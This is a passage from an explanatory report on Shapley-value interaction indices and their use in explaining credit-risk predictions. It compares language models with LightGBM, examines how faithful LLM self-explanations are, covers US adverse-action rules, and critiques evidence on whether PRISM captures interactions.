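This model has the same Shapley values as the one with the equation −1.5 + 0.3L − 0.5I, but that model's table would have zeros in place of the two entries of −0.1.

### Larger groups and the competing indices

An explanation that scores only single factors and pairs has to assign the effects of larger groups to those scores. When only single factors get scores, four requirements determine the scores uniquely. The scores for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the scores for each model, factors that the model treats alike must get equal scores, a factor with no effect must get zero, and the scores must add up to the whole change in the prediction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that many indices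 satisfy all four requirements once groups of factors get scores too. Each proposed index therefore adds a requirement or drops one.

The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy the last property, that the scores add up to the whole change. The ordinary Shapley values already add up to that change, and any scores for pairs are added to them. Three other indices do preserve the total, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) names them as the main ones in use.

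Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of n factors, the largest in the explanation, and correct the scores of smaller groups so that all the scores still sum to the correct total. With n = 1 they are Shapley values, and with n = 2 they are SHAP interaction values, with the two halves of each pair's score added together. When n equals the number of factors, they are the components themselves, since there are no larger groups left to account for.

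*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the *Shapley-Taylor index*. When an explanation stops at pairs, the index gives each single factor only the effect it has before any other factor is known. The pair terms include all the interactions among larger groups. In each order of the factors, a pair gets the second difference at the set of factors that precede both members, and the index averages this over all orders.

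*Faith-Shap* approximates v with scores for single factors and pairs. It chooses them so that, for any set of known factors, the scores for those factors and the pairs among them add up as closely as possible to v. The fit must be exact when no factors are known and when all of them are. Among the other sets, it gives the most weight to those with very few or nearly all of the factors.

For the borrower with the 60-month loan, explanations that stop at pairs look like this:

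| Group | Component in the model | n-Shapley (n = 2) and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Income | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| Loan term | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Loan amount and income | −0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Loan amount and term | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Income and term | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.12 | none | none |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

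Shapley-Taylor divides the three-way effect of 0.12 equally among the pairs. n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap both give each pair half of it. Because these shares add up to more than 0.12, both methods subtract the excess from the single factors' scores. These two methods agree here only because there are three factors. If four factors had a joint effect of 1, each pair would get 1/3 under n-Shapley values, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor, and each single factor would get −1/4, −1/5 and 0, respectively. All three methods also give scores to pairs that have no component in the model.

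Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their Shapley-Taylor index with a model that has three main effects of 1 and a three-way interaction of size c. They expect each pair to get c/3 and each factor to keep its 1, and Shapley-Taylor gives these values. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, and subtracting the pairs from the Shapley values then reduces the main effects. They print the reduced effect as 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6. Their other example is a majority rule, which for three factors outputs 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, although the rule depends on factors acting together. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

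Tsai and colleagues reply with the example of a team of 11 people. One person working alone achieves nothing. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. A sensible summary would be about 1 per person and about −0.1 per pair, and Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, the payoff for working alone, and divides the full team's payoff of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, which makes working together look beneficial.

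Each side has picked a case that suits its own index. On the three-factor majority rule, Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero. Shapley-Taylor stays close to the model's behaviour near the reference instance, while Faith-Shap is designed to fit well over all the background sets. People may reasonably want either. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three indices coincide with the components if the explanation includes groups as large as any that interact in the model, so the choice makes no difference for a model whose interactions involve only pairs. They assume that the calculation fills in missing factors without regard to the known ones, as it does with a reference instance.

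### Substituting for a factor or switching it off

Even when the index for a pair is correct, a negative value can mean redundancy, where the two factors do the same job, or it can equally mean that one factor switches the other off, as Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) follows a common convention in reading a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy.

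In a lending version of Oh's example, half of all borrowers have a large loan and, independently, half have a low income. A model outputs 1 for "high risk" and 0 otherwise, and v averages its output over all borrowers for any missing factor. One version of the model flags anyone with a large loan or a low income, and the borrower being assessed has both. Another version flags only people with a large loan and a low income, and the borrower has a large loan but a high income.

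| Known factors | Either is enough, borrower has both | Both are needed, borrower has only the large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loan amount only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction index | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Under the first model, low income is enough to make the borrower high-risk, so reducing the loan wouldn't change the prediction. Under the second, the loan has no effect because income is high, and the borrower isn't high-risk. The loan amount's Shapley value doesn't distinguish the cases either, as it is 0.125 in both. Income's Shapley value does differ, at 0.125 under the first model and −0.375 under the second.

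Oh proposes six labels for how a factor acts in a prediction: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant (another factor substitutes for it), gated (another factor switches it off) and reversed. Assigning them requires the factor's effect on its own, its effect alongside the borrower's other values, and the effect of those other values without it. Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained to imitate functions with known logic. Labels based only on a factor's own score and its pair score were never right for redundant or gated cases, but this failure is less serious than it sounds because that version had no way to tell the two apart. When Oh added the combined attribution of all the other factors, the same Shapley interaction scores identified 89% of redundant and 73% of gated cases. Oh's own method, which compares predictions directly, identified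 74% and 76%, respectively.

So the information is in a full set of Shapley-type scores, but not in the index for one pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues identified most of the influential pairs in a house-price model as substitutes by comparing the sign of each interaction with the signs of the main effects.

The running two-factor example shows why the label must apply to a factor rather than to the pair. A high income weakens the effect of the large loan from 0.4 to 0.2 without raising the risk itself, so under Oh's rules the loan amount would be labeled gated. The large loan strengthens the protective effect of income from −0.4 to −0.6, so income would be labeled amplified. Both labels result from the same interaction of −0.2. The interaction's sign also depends on the reference. A borrower who earns $120,000 and wants only $10,000 has L = −1 and I = 1, so the same coefficient gives an interaction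 of +0.2.

On real data, Oh compared pairs of factors whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels, depending on the dataset. In a model of wine quality, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but it acted on its own in one prediction, while the rest of the wine's properties amplified its effect in the other.

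### The price of longer explanations

With 12 factors, an explanation that stops at pairs has 12 single scores and 66 pair scores. Including triples adds 220 more, and the full set has 4,095 components, not counting the constant. The 21 borrower details in the credit prompt described earlier form 210 pairs and 1,330 triples.

Each second difference requires four predictions. If a language model had to make them separately for 66 pairs with ten background sets per pair, one loan would take 2,640 predictions, compared with PRISM's 240. If the random errors in the replies are independent and equally large, a second difference also has 1.4 times the error of the simple difference used for a Shapley value. Interactions in larger groups are even harder to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested functions with a single interaction of known size and needed many samples even for a group of three. They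 could detect an interaction in a group of seven but not measure it precisely, and small samples produced false effects for smaller groups.

Faster methods exist for some of these calculations. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives formulas for calculating the indices from a tree-based stand-in for the model, and *TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up Faith-Shap, whose fit involves every possible set of factors. But the output is still just as long. Xu and colleagues computed the full set of components for one prediction of bicycle rentals and got 751 non-zero terms. For the Covid-19 patient they got 2,516, after half an hour of computing. It is hard to know what a doctor could do with these terms. For example, age and hypertension together improved the patient's chances by 7.8 points, while age, hypertension, diabetes and race together reduced them by 9.0.

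iSHAP, the proposed alternative, sorts the factors into groups that interact strongly and gives each group one score. A statistical test first rules out pairs with no clear interaction. A search then chooses the groups by balancing how well they reproduce the prediction against how many pairs they contain. For the bicycle rentals, ordinary SHAP had treated winter as raising demand and a medium temperature as lowering it. iSHAP grouped season, humidity and temperature, and the explanation became that the day was dry and fairly warm for winter.

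Xu and colleagues also tested how well explanations predict a model's output for new cases, made by mixing the factors of two existing cases. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's scores explained about 90% of the variation in the output. SHAP explained 60–70%, as did the full set of n-Shapley values, despite having more terms. iSHAP's drawback is that each factor can belong to only one group. If income interacts with loan amount and, separately, with length of employment, iSHAP must either group all three or leave out one interaction.

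People find even a single interaction difficult to read from a chart. In a user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays interactions, all the participants were experienced with machine learning and all struggled with the display of interaction effects, though three eventually felt that they understood it. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for ordinary users, found that only a few participants could correctly interpret a heatmap of two interacting factors. These findings concern particular displays, and a sentence such as "your income halves the effect of the larger loan" may be easier to follow, but someone still has to choose which of the 66 pairs to describe.

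### When single scores are exact

If a model has no interactions, separate interaction terms would all be zero, and single-factor Shapley values recover each factor's effect exactly, even when that effect rises and falls in complicated ways. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds even when the factors are strongly correlated, again provided that the calculation fills in missing factors without regard to the known ones. If it instead uses values typical of people who resemble the borrower, the factors must be independent for the result to hold. When they trained an interaction-free model on US census data and explained it with standard SHAP software, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

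Some evidence suggests that people also find the equal division natural. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 people that a patient's risk score rises from 20 to 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An even split was the most common answer. But the task didn't let people assign points to the combination, so it can't show that they would prefer two numbers to three, with the third for the combination.

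In practice, single scores lose more when a model's predictions rely more strongly on interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of trained model on four datasets. The models without interactions were fairly accurate on all four, though at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbour models relied very heavily on interactions and tended to be less accurate than the models without any.

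## The view that credit attributions should come from a trained model

Some researchers think lenders should compute credit attributions from a model trained on their records of past loans rather than from a language model, even if the language model's attributions include separate terms for interactions. The trained model tends to predict default better than a language model with only general knowledge. It also returns the same output each time for the same borrower, so varying replies add no noise to its attributions. These researchers would use a language model, if at all, to put the attributions into words.

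### Why lenders need reasons factor by factor

A US lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the main reasons in an adverse-action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require this. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that the reasons must be specific and accurate whatever kind of model the lender uses (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew that circular and a later one about the same notices (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty remains because the circulars only interpreted the law.

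The bureau then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern disparate impact (policies that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group), discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes. None concerns the reasons for a refusal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October to challenge the amendments. Some states go further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

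A notice that gives the main reasons has to name particular factors, so one score per factor is convenient. But interactions still affect whether the notice helps the applicant. In the two-factor loan example, the $30,000 loan had a positive Shapley value for the borrower earning $240,000, even though a smaller loan would have raised that person's predicted risk.

### Language models compared with LightGBM

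AlMarri and colleagues made the comparison in October 2025 with LightGBM, which builds its predictions from many small decision trees. They trained it on 80% of about 396,000 LendingClub loans issued between 2007 and 2016 and tested it on the rest. Three small open language models predicted the same test loans without any solved examples. The table gives each model's AUROC, followed by the average size of its SHAP values for six of the 21 factors, based on 250 loans.

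| | LightGBM | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Loan amount | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

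LightGBM ranked borrowers best, and combining its predictions with Gemma's lowered the AUROC to 0.70. PRISM's scores of about 0.65, on a different sample of LendingClub loans, are in the same range as those of the small language models. LightGBM had the advantage of training on the outcomes of more than 300,000 loans, while the language models were given none. But a lender with a long loan history would have the same advantage.

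The rankings of factors differ less than they appear to in the table. Grade is LendingClub's own rating of a loan, from A to G, and sub-grade divides each letter into five steps. LightGBM depends mostly on sub-grade and the language models on grade, so there is little disagreement here about what makes a loan risky. The models differ more clearly on the length of the loan, which affects LightGBM's predictions but hardly affects Gemma's or Qwen's.

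AlMarri and colleagues also describe importance as more spread out in the language models, and suggest that these models may be using interactions between factors. But spread-out importance doesn't imply interactions, since a logistic regression can spread its weight over 20 factors and contain none. The spread also isn't obvious in the ten factors for which they print scores, where the top factor accounts for 26% of the total in LightGBM, 30% in Gemma and 37% in Qwen.

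Interest rate is the strangest case, because a higher rate goes with a higher predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but a lower one in all three language models. A lender who relied on LightGBM's attributions might have to tell an applicant that a high interest rate had counted in their favour.

The probable cause is that the rate follows closely from the sub-grade, so the data can hardly separate the two. Suppose that the best sub-grade pays 6% and the rate rises by half a percentage point with each step down. If s is the number of steps and r the rate, one model might be

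log-odds of default = −2 + 0.05s

and another might be

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.1s − 0.1(r − 6).

Because r − 6 always equals 0.5s, the two models make identical predictions for every real loan. For a loan ten steps down, at 11%, both give −1.5. With the best sub-grade and its 6% rate as the reference, the first model's attributions are 0.5 for sub-grade and 0 for the rate. The second model's are 1.0 and −0.5. Both sets of attributions are correct, and neither model contains an interaction.

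Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a similar shift in another credit dataset. Interest rate and a past default had some of the largest coefficients in a logistic regression, but ranked 12th and 16th out of 17 in a more complex model. The complex model used the loan's grade, which already reflects both, in their place. They warn that a refusal notice based on this model would leave out the past default, even though the default had influenced the decision through the grade.

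### Agreement on three financial tasks

In a follow-up that December, AlMarri and colleagues added two tasks besides loan repayment: predicting which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, and which of 23,001 licensed finance workers in Hong Kong would not renew their licence the next month. They tested four open models, with three to nine billion parameters, and compared their SHAP values with LightGBM's. The table shows the range of the four models' AUROCs, the average share of factors with the same direction as in LightGBM (guessing would give 50%), and the average Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two models rank the factors identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

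| Task | AUROC | Same direction as LightGBM | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bankruptcy | 0.52–0.64 | 55% | 0.04 |
| Loan repayment | 0.59–0.67 | 60% | 0.15 |
| Licence expiry | 0.43–0.60 | 58% | −0.19 |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the language models classify cases very differently from LightGBM. They advise against using language models for credit decisions without further safeguards, but would allow them in pilots where data are scarce, or as an extra signal alongside a trained model.

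Poor predictions may explain some of the disagreement. On licence expiry, two of the four models had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. But on loan repayment, the more accurate models did not agree more with LightGBM. Gemma-2-9B had the highest AUROC, 0.67, and matched LightGBM's direction on six of the 12 numerical factors, with a tau of zero. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest AUROC, 0.59, and matched LightGBM's direction on nine. With so few models and factors, the pattern may be chance, but these results don't support treating agreement with LightGBM as a sign of quality.

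### What the models say about themselves

A lender might ask the language model for its reasons instead of computing attributions. In the October paper, AlMarri and colleagues looked closely at two factors, sub-grade and debt-to-income ratio, in each of three models. The direction the model stated matched the SHAP values in five of these six comparisons. The exception was Gemma's debt-to-income ratio, described earlier. They are harsher in their abstract, where they write that self-explanations often fail to match.

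The follow-up better supports the harsher conclusion. Averaged over the three tasks, the stated directions matched the computed ones for 25% to 57% of factors, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would match 33%. The mismatches included some of the factors that most influenced the predictions.

The prompt's wording may have caused some of the mismatches, because it called one outcome the "positive class". In the bankruptcy task that class is bankruptcy, so a model that answered "positive" to mean "good for the company" would be marked wrong. When the prompt also requested a rationale, the answers matched for 52% of factors on loan repayment, where the positive class is the good outcome, but for only 36% on bankruptcy and 40% on licence expiry. Other differences between the tasks could also explain this gap.

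In *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and Ma of American Express asked three small models to classify applicants in a German credit dataset and explain their decisions. They read and annotated the explanations for 100 cases instead of comparing them with attributions. Depending on the model and the type of case, 16–32% of the explanations contained a factual error and 52–82% contained contradictory reasoning, such as an unfavourable detail given as grounds for a favourable classification.

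An interaction could make a few of those contradictory explanations correct. For the borrower earning $240,000 in the two-factor example, the larger loan lowers the model's predicted risk, but an annotator who assumed that larger loans are always worse would mark an explanation that says so as contradictory. With models this small, though, most of the contradictions are probably mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues also report that faulty explanations are linked to wrong classifications, which would make them a useful warning sign. Their statistics don't establish this link. The p-values match a test of whether four combinations (a right or wrong answer, with or without an error in the explanation) are equally common, and rare errors alone would make them unequal. For the positive cases given to Llama-3.2-3B, the published figures imply that the model was right roughly half the time whether or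 not its explanation contained a factual error.

### Asking a language model to explain a trained one

Another option is to use a trained model to make the decision and a language model to explain it. Geng and colleagues tested this in 2026 with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 24 factors from LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011, and used 500 test loans.

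The prompt listed the factors in order of importance and told the language models to copy the list exactly. They did so in all but one of 3,000 attempts, which shows only that they can copy. In the exception, a model changed a factor's name from "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

Without the list, the models had to infer which four factors had mattered most, a task similar to writing a refusal notice. Choosing four of the 24 factors at random would get 17% right on average. Some prompts included two solved examples, the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

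| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

The examples helped in every case, but GPT-4-turbo and Claude gained much more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost. When Geng and colleagues asked for all 24 factors in order, the examples improved Claude's ordering for the logistic regression but hardly changed it for XGBoost. (Gemini never produced a complete list.)

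Geng and colleagues link the weaker gains to XGBoost's interactions, but their comparison cannot separate interactions from non-linearity. XGBoost can also learn a non-linear main effect, such as risk dropping sharply once income passes some threshold, and two examples are too few to show where that threshold lies. The reference rankings are also calculated differently, using coefficient times value for the logistic regression and SHAP values for XGBoost. These methods use different baselines unless the inputs have been centred on their averages.

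Even the example borrowers differ between the two models. The low-risk example for the logistic regression had a recorded income of $6 million and wanted $5,000 for home improvements, while the one for XGBoost earned $112,000 and wanted $3,500. A language model could also raise its score by repeating the factors named in the examples. This would work better for the logistic regression if the same few factors dominate for most borrowers, and Geng and colleagues describe its contributions as more uniform.

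A cleaner test would add a version of XGBoost whose trees each make a single split. Each tree would then use only one factor, so the log-odds would be a sum of single-factor curves, which can be non-linear but contain no interactions. If this version were as hard for language models to explain as the full one, with SHAP values and the same example borrowers for both, non-linearity would be enough to explain the difficulty.

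### A written explanation that reversed its evidence

Copying a ranking is easier than turning attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng combined four tree-based models with a neural network and reached an AUROC of 0.954 on a public dataset of 32,581 applications, compared with 0.866 for logistic regression. They then gave phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, an applicant's four leading factors and the direction of each, and asked it for a short explanation.

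In the audited case, a 34-year-old earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the predicted risk of default was 94%. The loan amount was by far the largest factor, yet the explanation didn't mention it. The explanation gave age, income and the venture as reasons for the high risk, although all three had negative attributions, meaning they lowered the predicted risk.

Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2's general associations about credit overrode the figures. This could explain the error about the venture, since lending to new businesses is widely seen as risky, but not the one about income, since a good income is usually associated with safer borrowers. One case with a weak model isn't enough to estimate how often such errors happen. Their proposed safeguard takes little effort in any event, because software can check that the explanation uses only factors from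 the supplied list, gives their directions correctly, and includes the largest one.

The audit also contains some apparent evidence of interactions, though a main effect could produce the same pattern. Among 100 applicants, the attribution for income had its more common sign only 53% of the time, which Pratama and Tseng explain partly by an interaction with the size of the loan. But a main effect of income would also tend to give people with high and low incomes opposite signs, as with the heart-disease readings in PRISM's examples.

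Their data suggest a practical way to report one kind of interaction. The factor with the highest average importance was the loan as a share of income. A ratio like this combines two inputs before they reach the model, so their joint effect can appear in a single attribution. "The loan is too large for your income" is also a reason an applicant can understand.

### Faithfulness to the model that decides

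A language model's attribution can disagree with LightGBM's and still describe the language model accurately, because the two models may reason differently. In the two-factor example, a $30,000 loan to someone earning $60,000 had a Shapley value of 0.4 in the model with an interaction and 0.3 in the one without, and each value was correct for its own model. If the first were a language model, one would test the 0.4 by changing the loan amount and querying that model again, not by comparing it with LightGBM's attributions.

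Pratama and Tseng apply the same principle to their own system. They computed attributions for the whole combination of models because attributions from one component "would describe a model that is not the one making the decision". By the same reasoning, a lender should explain the model it uses to decide, whether that is a language model or LightGBM, and an explanation of LightGBM should include its odd treatment of interest rates.

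The accuracy results therefore help a lender choose a model, and they favour a trained model wherever there are enough past loans. They provide little evidence about whether Shapley values capture a language model's interactions. Rankings and overall directions summarise many borrowers, so even perfect agreement with LightGBM would not show whether the effect of a larger loan depends on income in either model.

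The gap in accuracy may also have narrowed. The small open models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have superseded GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results on self-explanations are probably out of date too, since Mayne and colleagues got better results with larger and more recent models. LightGBM's reversed interest rate is less likely to have changed, since it seems to come from how LendingClub priced its loans.

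## Whether a difference between conditioned averages shows an interaction

The main evidence that PRISM captures interactions is a pair of averages. Among people earning over $120,000, income had an average attribution of −0.65 for those with large loans and −0.26 for those with small ones. This gap doesn't prove that income interacts with another feature, because these people have different incomes and the attributions are estimates. It would be proof if they all had exactly the same income and the attributions were exact.

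### Borrowers with identical values

Assume the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and a fixed reference instance fills in any missing factors. Then a factor's Shapley value depends on that factor alone if and only if the factor takes part in no interaction.

Under the equal-division rule, the loan amount's Shapley value is its own component, f_L, plus its share of every larger component that includes it. If the loan amount has no interactions, its Shapley value is just f_L, which depends only on the loan amount.

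The other direction relies on a component being zero whenever one of its factors is at its reference value. For example, the component for loan and income is v(both) − v(loan) − v(income) + v(neither). If the borrower earns the typical $60,000, learning the income doesn't change v, so v(both) equals v(loan), v(income) equals v(neither), and the component is zero. The terms of larger components cancel in pairs in the same way.

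Now suppose the loan's Shapley value never changes when other factors change. It equals f_L when all the other factors are at their reference values, so it must equal f_L for every borrower, and the shares of the larger components must always add up to zero. For a borrower who differs from the reference only in loan amount and income, the only such share is half of the component for that pair, so that component is zero. The same argument shows that the component for every other pair that includes the loan amount is zero. If the loan term differs too, the only share left is a third of the three-way component, so that component is also zero. Repeating the argument with larger groups shows that the loan amount has no interactions with other factors.

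Günther and colleagues' version, described earlier, covers all the factors at once. With a single reference instance, the result holds for one factor at a time, as required for a check on loan amount or income. Herbinger and colleagues prove a similar result for several effect measures, including SHAP. They show that, among cases with the same level of a factor, any spread in that factor's effect comes only from its interactions.

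If two borrowers have the same loan amount but different exact Shapley values for it, the loan amount interacts with another factor. Matching values could still leave an interaction undetected, however many borrowers are compared, because ruling one out requires the value to stay the same for every possible combination of the other factors.

### Half of a pairwise interaction

When a gap does come from an interaction between just two factors, it is only half of the change in their joint effect. If such an interaction fully explained PRISM's gap of 0.39, the protective effect of a high income would differ by 0.78 between large and small loans. This is a big difference, because adding 0.78 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

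But doubling the gap doesn't always give the correct figure. The earlier three-factor example had an interaction of −0.2 between loan and income and one of 0.12 among loan, income and term. For a 60-month loan of $30,000, the loan's Shapley value falls from 0.40 to 0.34 when income rises from $60,000 to $120,000. With the term and income known, the loan's effect falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The correct figure is therefore 0.08, but doubling the 0.06 gap in Shapley values gives 0.12.

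### Different incomes in the same cell

A band such as "over $120,000" has no upper limit, so the people in it can have very different incomes. Suppose a model has no interactions, and income changes the log-odds of default by −0.4 for every $60,000 above the typical $60,000. Someone earning $180,000 then gets an income attribution of −0.8, regardless of loan size. If people in the top band with large loans earn $190,000 on average and those with small loans earn $130,000, their average income attributions are −0.87 and −0.47.

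The gap is 0.40, almost the same as PRISM's 0.39, even though the model has no interactions. These incomes are invented, and Nan and colleagues do not report the real averages, so this is a possible explanation that needs checking. The direction is at least plausible, since people with higher incomes can usually borrow more.

PRISM's two averages are harder to reproduce than the gap between them. If the attribution is proportional to income above $60,000, then −0.65 and −0.26 mean that the large borrowers' average income exceeds $60,000 by 2.5 times as much as the small borrowers' does. The small borrowers all earn over $120,000, so the large borrowers would have to average more than $210,000. If the small borrowers averaged $150,000, the large borrowers would have to average $285,000. One or two very high earners could raise the average of a small cell that much, but this seems unlikely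 in a large one. If extra income matters less at higher incomes, the difference in incomes would have to be even bigger.

The proportional model is only a rough guide because the language model may respond to income in steps. One borrower in PRISM's case tables earns $65,000 and has an income attribution of −0.27, about the same as the average for people with small loans who earn over $120,000.

Different incomes within a band also can't easily explain the other half of PRISM's check, in which large loans had a lower attribution for people earning over $120,000 than for people earning less. If wealthier people borrow more, the top earners in the over-$30,000 loan band should have loans at least as large as everyone else's. In a model without interactions, their attributions for loan amount would then be equal or higher. PRISM's average for them was lower, at 0.18. Two borrowers in the case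 tables who wanted exactly $30,000 had attributions of 0.45 (earning $65,000) and 0.48 (earning $42,000). As far as this problem is concerned, the loan-amount averages are better evidence of an interaction than the more striking income averages.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in ordinary regression. In *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, Thoresen (2019) took a model in which the effects of two correlated factors add up, split each factor into "high" and "low", and looked for an interaction between them. If the factors are normally distributed and have the same cut-off, a false interaction appears unless the cut-off is the median or the two effects cancel. It can appear even if only one of the factors affects the outcome. That case is the closest to PRISM's check, because the attribution for income leaves out the main effect of the loan.

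The size of the false interaction depends a good deal on the shape of the factors' distribution. In one set of simulations, Thoresen gave the factors a correlation of 0.5 and cut both at the 60th percentile. With normally distributed factors, the false interaction was −0.16, compared with main effects of about 1.9. With a distribution that had a long upper tail, as incomes do, it was 1.38, compared with main effects of about 2.8.

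Thoresen measures a double difference, which is how much the change across one factor's levels differs between two levels of the other. PRISM compares two cells within the top income band, which is simpler but more vulnerable to correlation between the factors. Suppose income and loan amount are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and we cut both at the median. From Thoresen's formulas, people above the median on both have incomes averaging 0.90 standard deviations above the mean, while people with high incomes and below-median loans average 0.60. The double difference is zero in this case, but the two high-income cells still differ in average income, and their attributions for income would differ too.

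Thoresen also gives an example from Norwegian health surveys of 132,150 people. In a model of deaths from heart attacks, the interaction between body mass index and blood pressure was −0.01 in log-odds for each unit of body mass index and each 10 mmHg. When the model instead used only whether people were obese and whether they had high blood pressure, the interaction was −0.41. Obesity multiplied the odds of death by 2.25 for people with normal blood pressure and by 1.49 for people with high blood pressure.

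Part of that −0.41 may be real, because the −0.01 applies to much smaller differences in body mass index and blood pressure. If obese people's body mass index is 8 units higher on average and hypertensive people's blood pressure is 27 mmHg higher (plausible but assumed figures), the original interaction would produce about −0.2 between the groups. Sorting people into categories may therefore have doubled the interaction rather than created all of it.

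### An interaction with a third factor

Suppose now that everyone in both cells has the same income, so differences in income can't explain the gap. Other factors, such as interest rate, may still differ, but they contribute to the gap only if they interact with income, because their own effects belong to their own attributions. A gap between exact averages would therefore still show an interaction, but perhaps not the one between income and loan amount.

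The length of the loan is an obvious candidate. In PRISM's case tables, both of the $30,000 loans run for 60 months, and the loans of $1,500 and $10,000 run for 36. Suppose a model follows the equation

log-odds of default = −1.5 + 0.4L − 0.4I + 0.5T − 0.3IT

where T is 1 for a 60-month loan and 0 for a 36-month loan. Income matters more for long loans, and nothing interacts with the loan amount. For someone earning $120,000, income has a Shapley value of −0.55 with a 60-month loan and −0.40 with a 36-month loan. If all the large loans are long and all the small ones are short, the averages differ by 0.15, and it looks as though income protects people more when they borrow more.

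For the loan-amount averages, the third factor would have to vary with income. The debt-to-income ratio is a natural candidate, because the same debts are a smaller share of a higher income. Interest rate is another, if wealthier people pay less. But if its correlation with income were only −0.1 and the relationship were linear, people with incomes one standard deviation above average would, on average, pay a rate only 0.1 standard deviations below average. Interest rate would then need a very strong interaction with loan amount to produce a large gap. Still, a weak correlation across all borrowers can hide larger differences between particular cells. A few extreme incomes, like the $6 million in Geng and colleagues' data, can also weaken the correlation.

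Nan and colleagues conclude that PRISM takes interactions into account. An interaction between income and loan term would support that conclusion as well as one between income and loan amount would, but it wouldn't support their more specific interpretation, that a high income makes a large loan less risky. Lundberg and colleagues resolved the same ambiguity in their blood-pressure plot by calculating the interaction with age separately.

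### Few loans and noisy replies

Large loans to people with high incomes are probably rare in the data. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average amount of $12,647 across 894,013 36-month LendingClub loans. Longer loans may well be larger, but a loan of over $30,000 is still far from typical. PRISM's test sample had only 300 loans, so dividing them by both loan amount and income leaves some groups with few borrowers.

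How much a gap of 0.39 means depends heavily on the number of borrowers. Suppose the attribution for income has a standard deviation of 0.4 among the borrowers in a cell, which is roughly one point on PRISM's risk scale. With five borrowers in each of two cells, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.25, so a gap of 0.39 could easily be chance. With 20 in each, the standard error is 0.13, and the gap is three times the standard error. Even that would be less convincing if someone had picked the two cells from the whole grid because they differed so much.

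The language model's replies also add noise. PRISM's ten background sets don't give ten separate measurements in its table version, which puts all ten pairs into one prompt and gets one reply. In that reply, the model may add an extra point of risk for a mortgage in every pair. The next time, it may add nothing. Averaging over the ten pairs doesn't remove an error that they all share.

The case tables are consistent with this. Every factor at its reference value gets an attribution of exactly 0.00, so the model seems to give identical rows in the same table identical scores, unless the software skips those factors. Noise that could create a gap is more likely to come from differences between replies.

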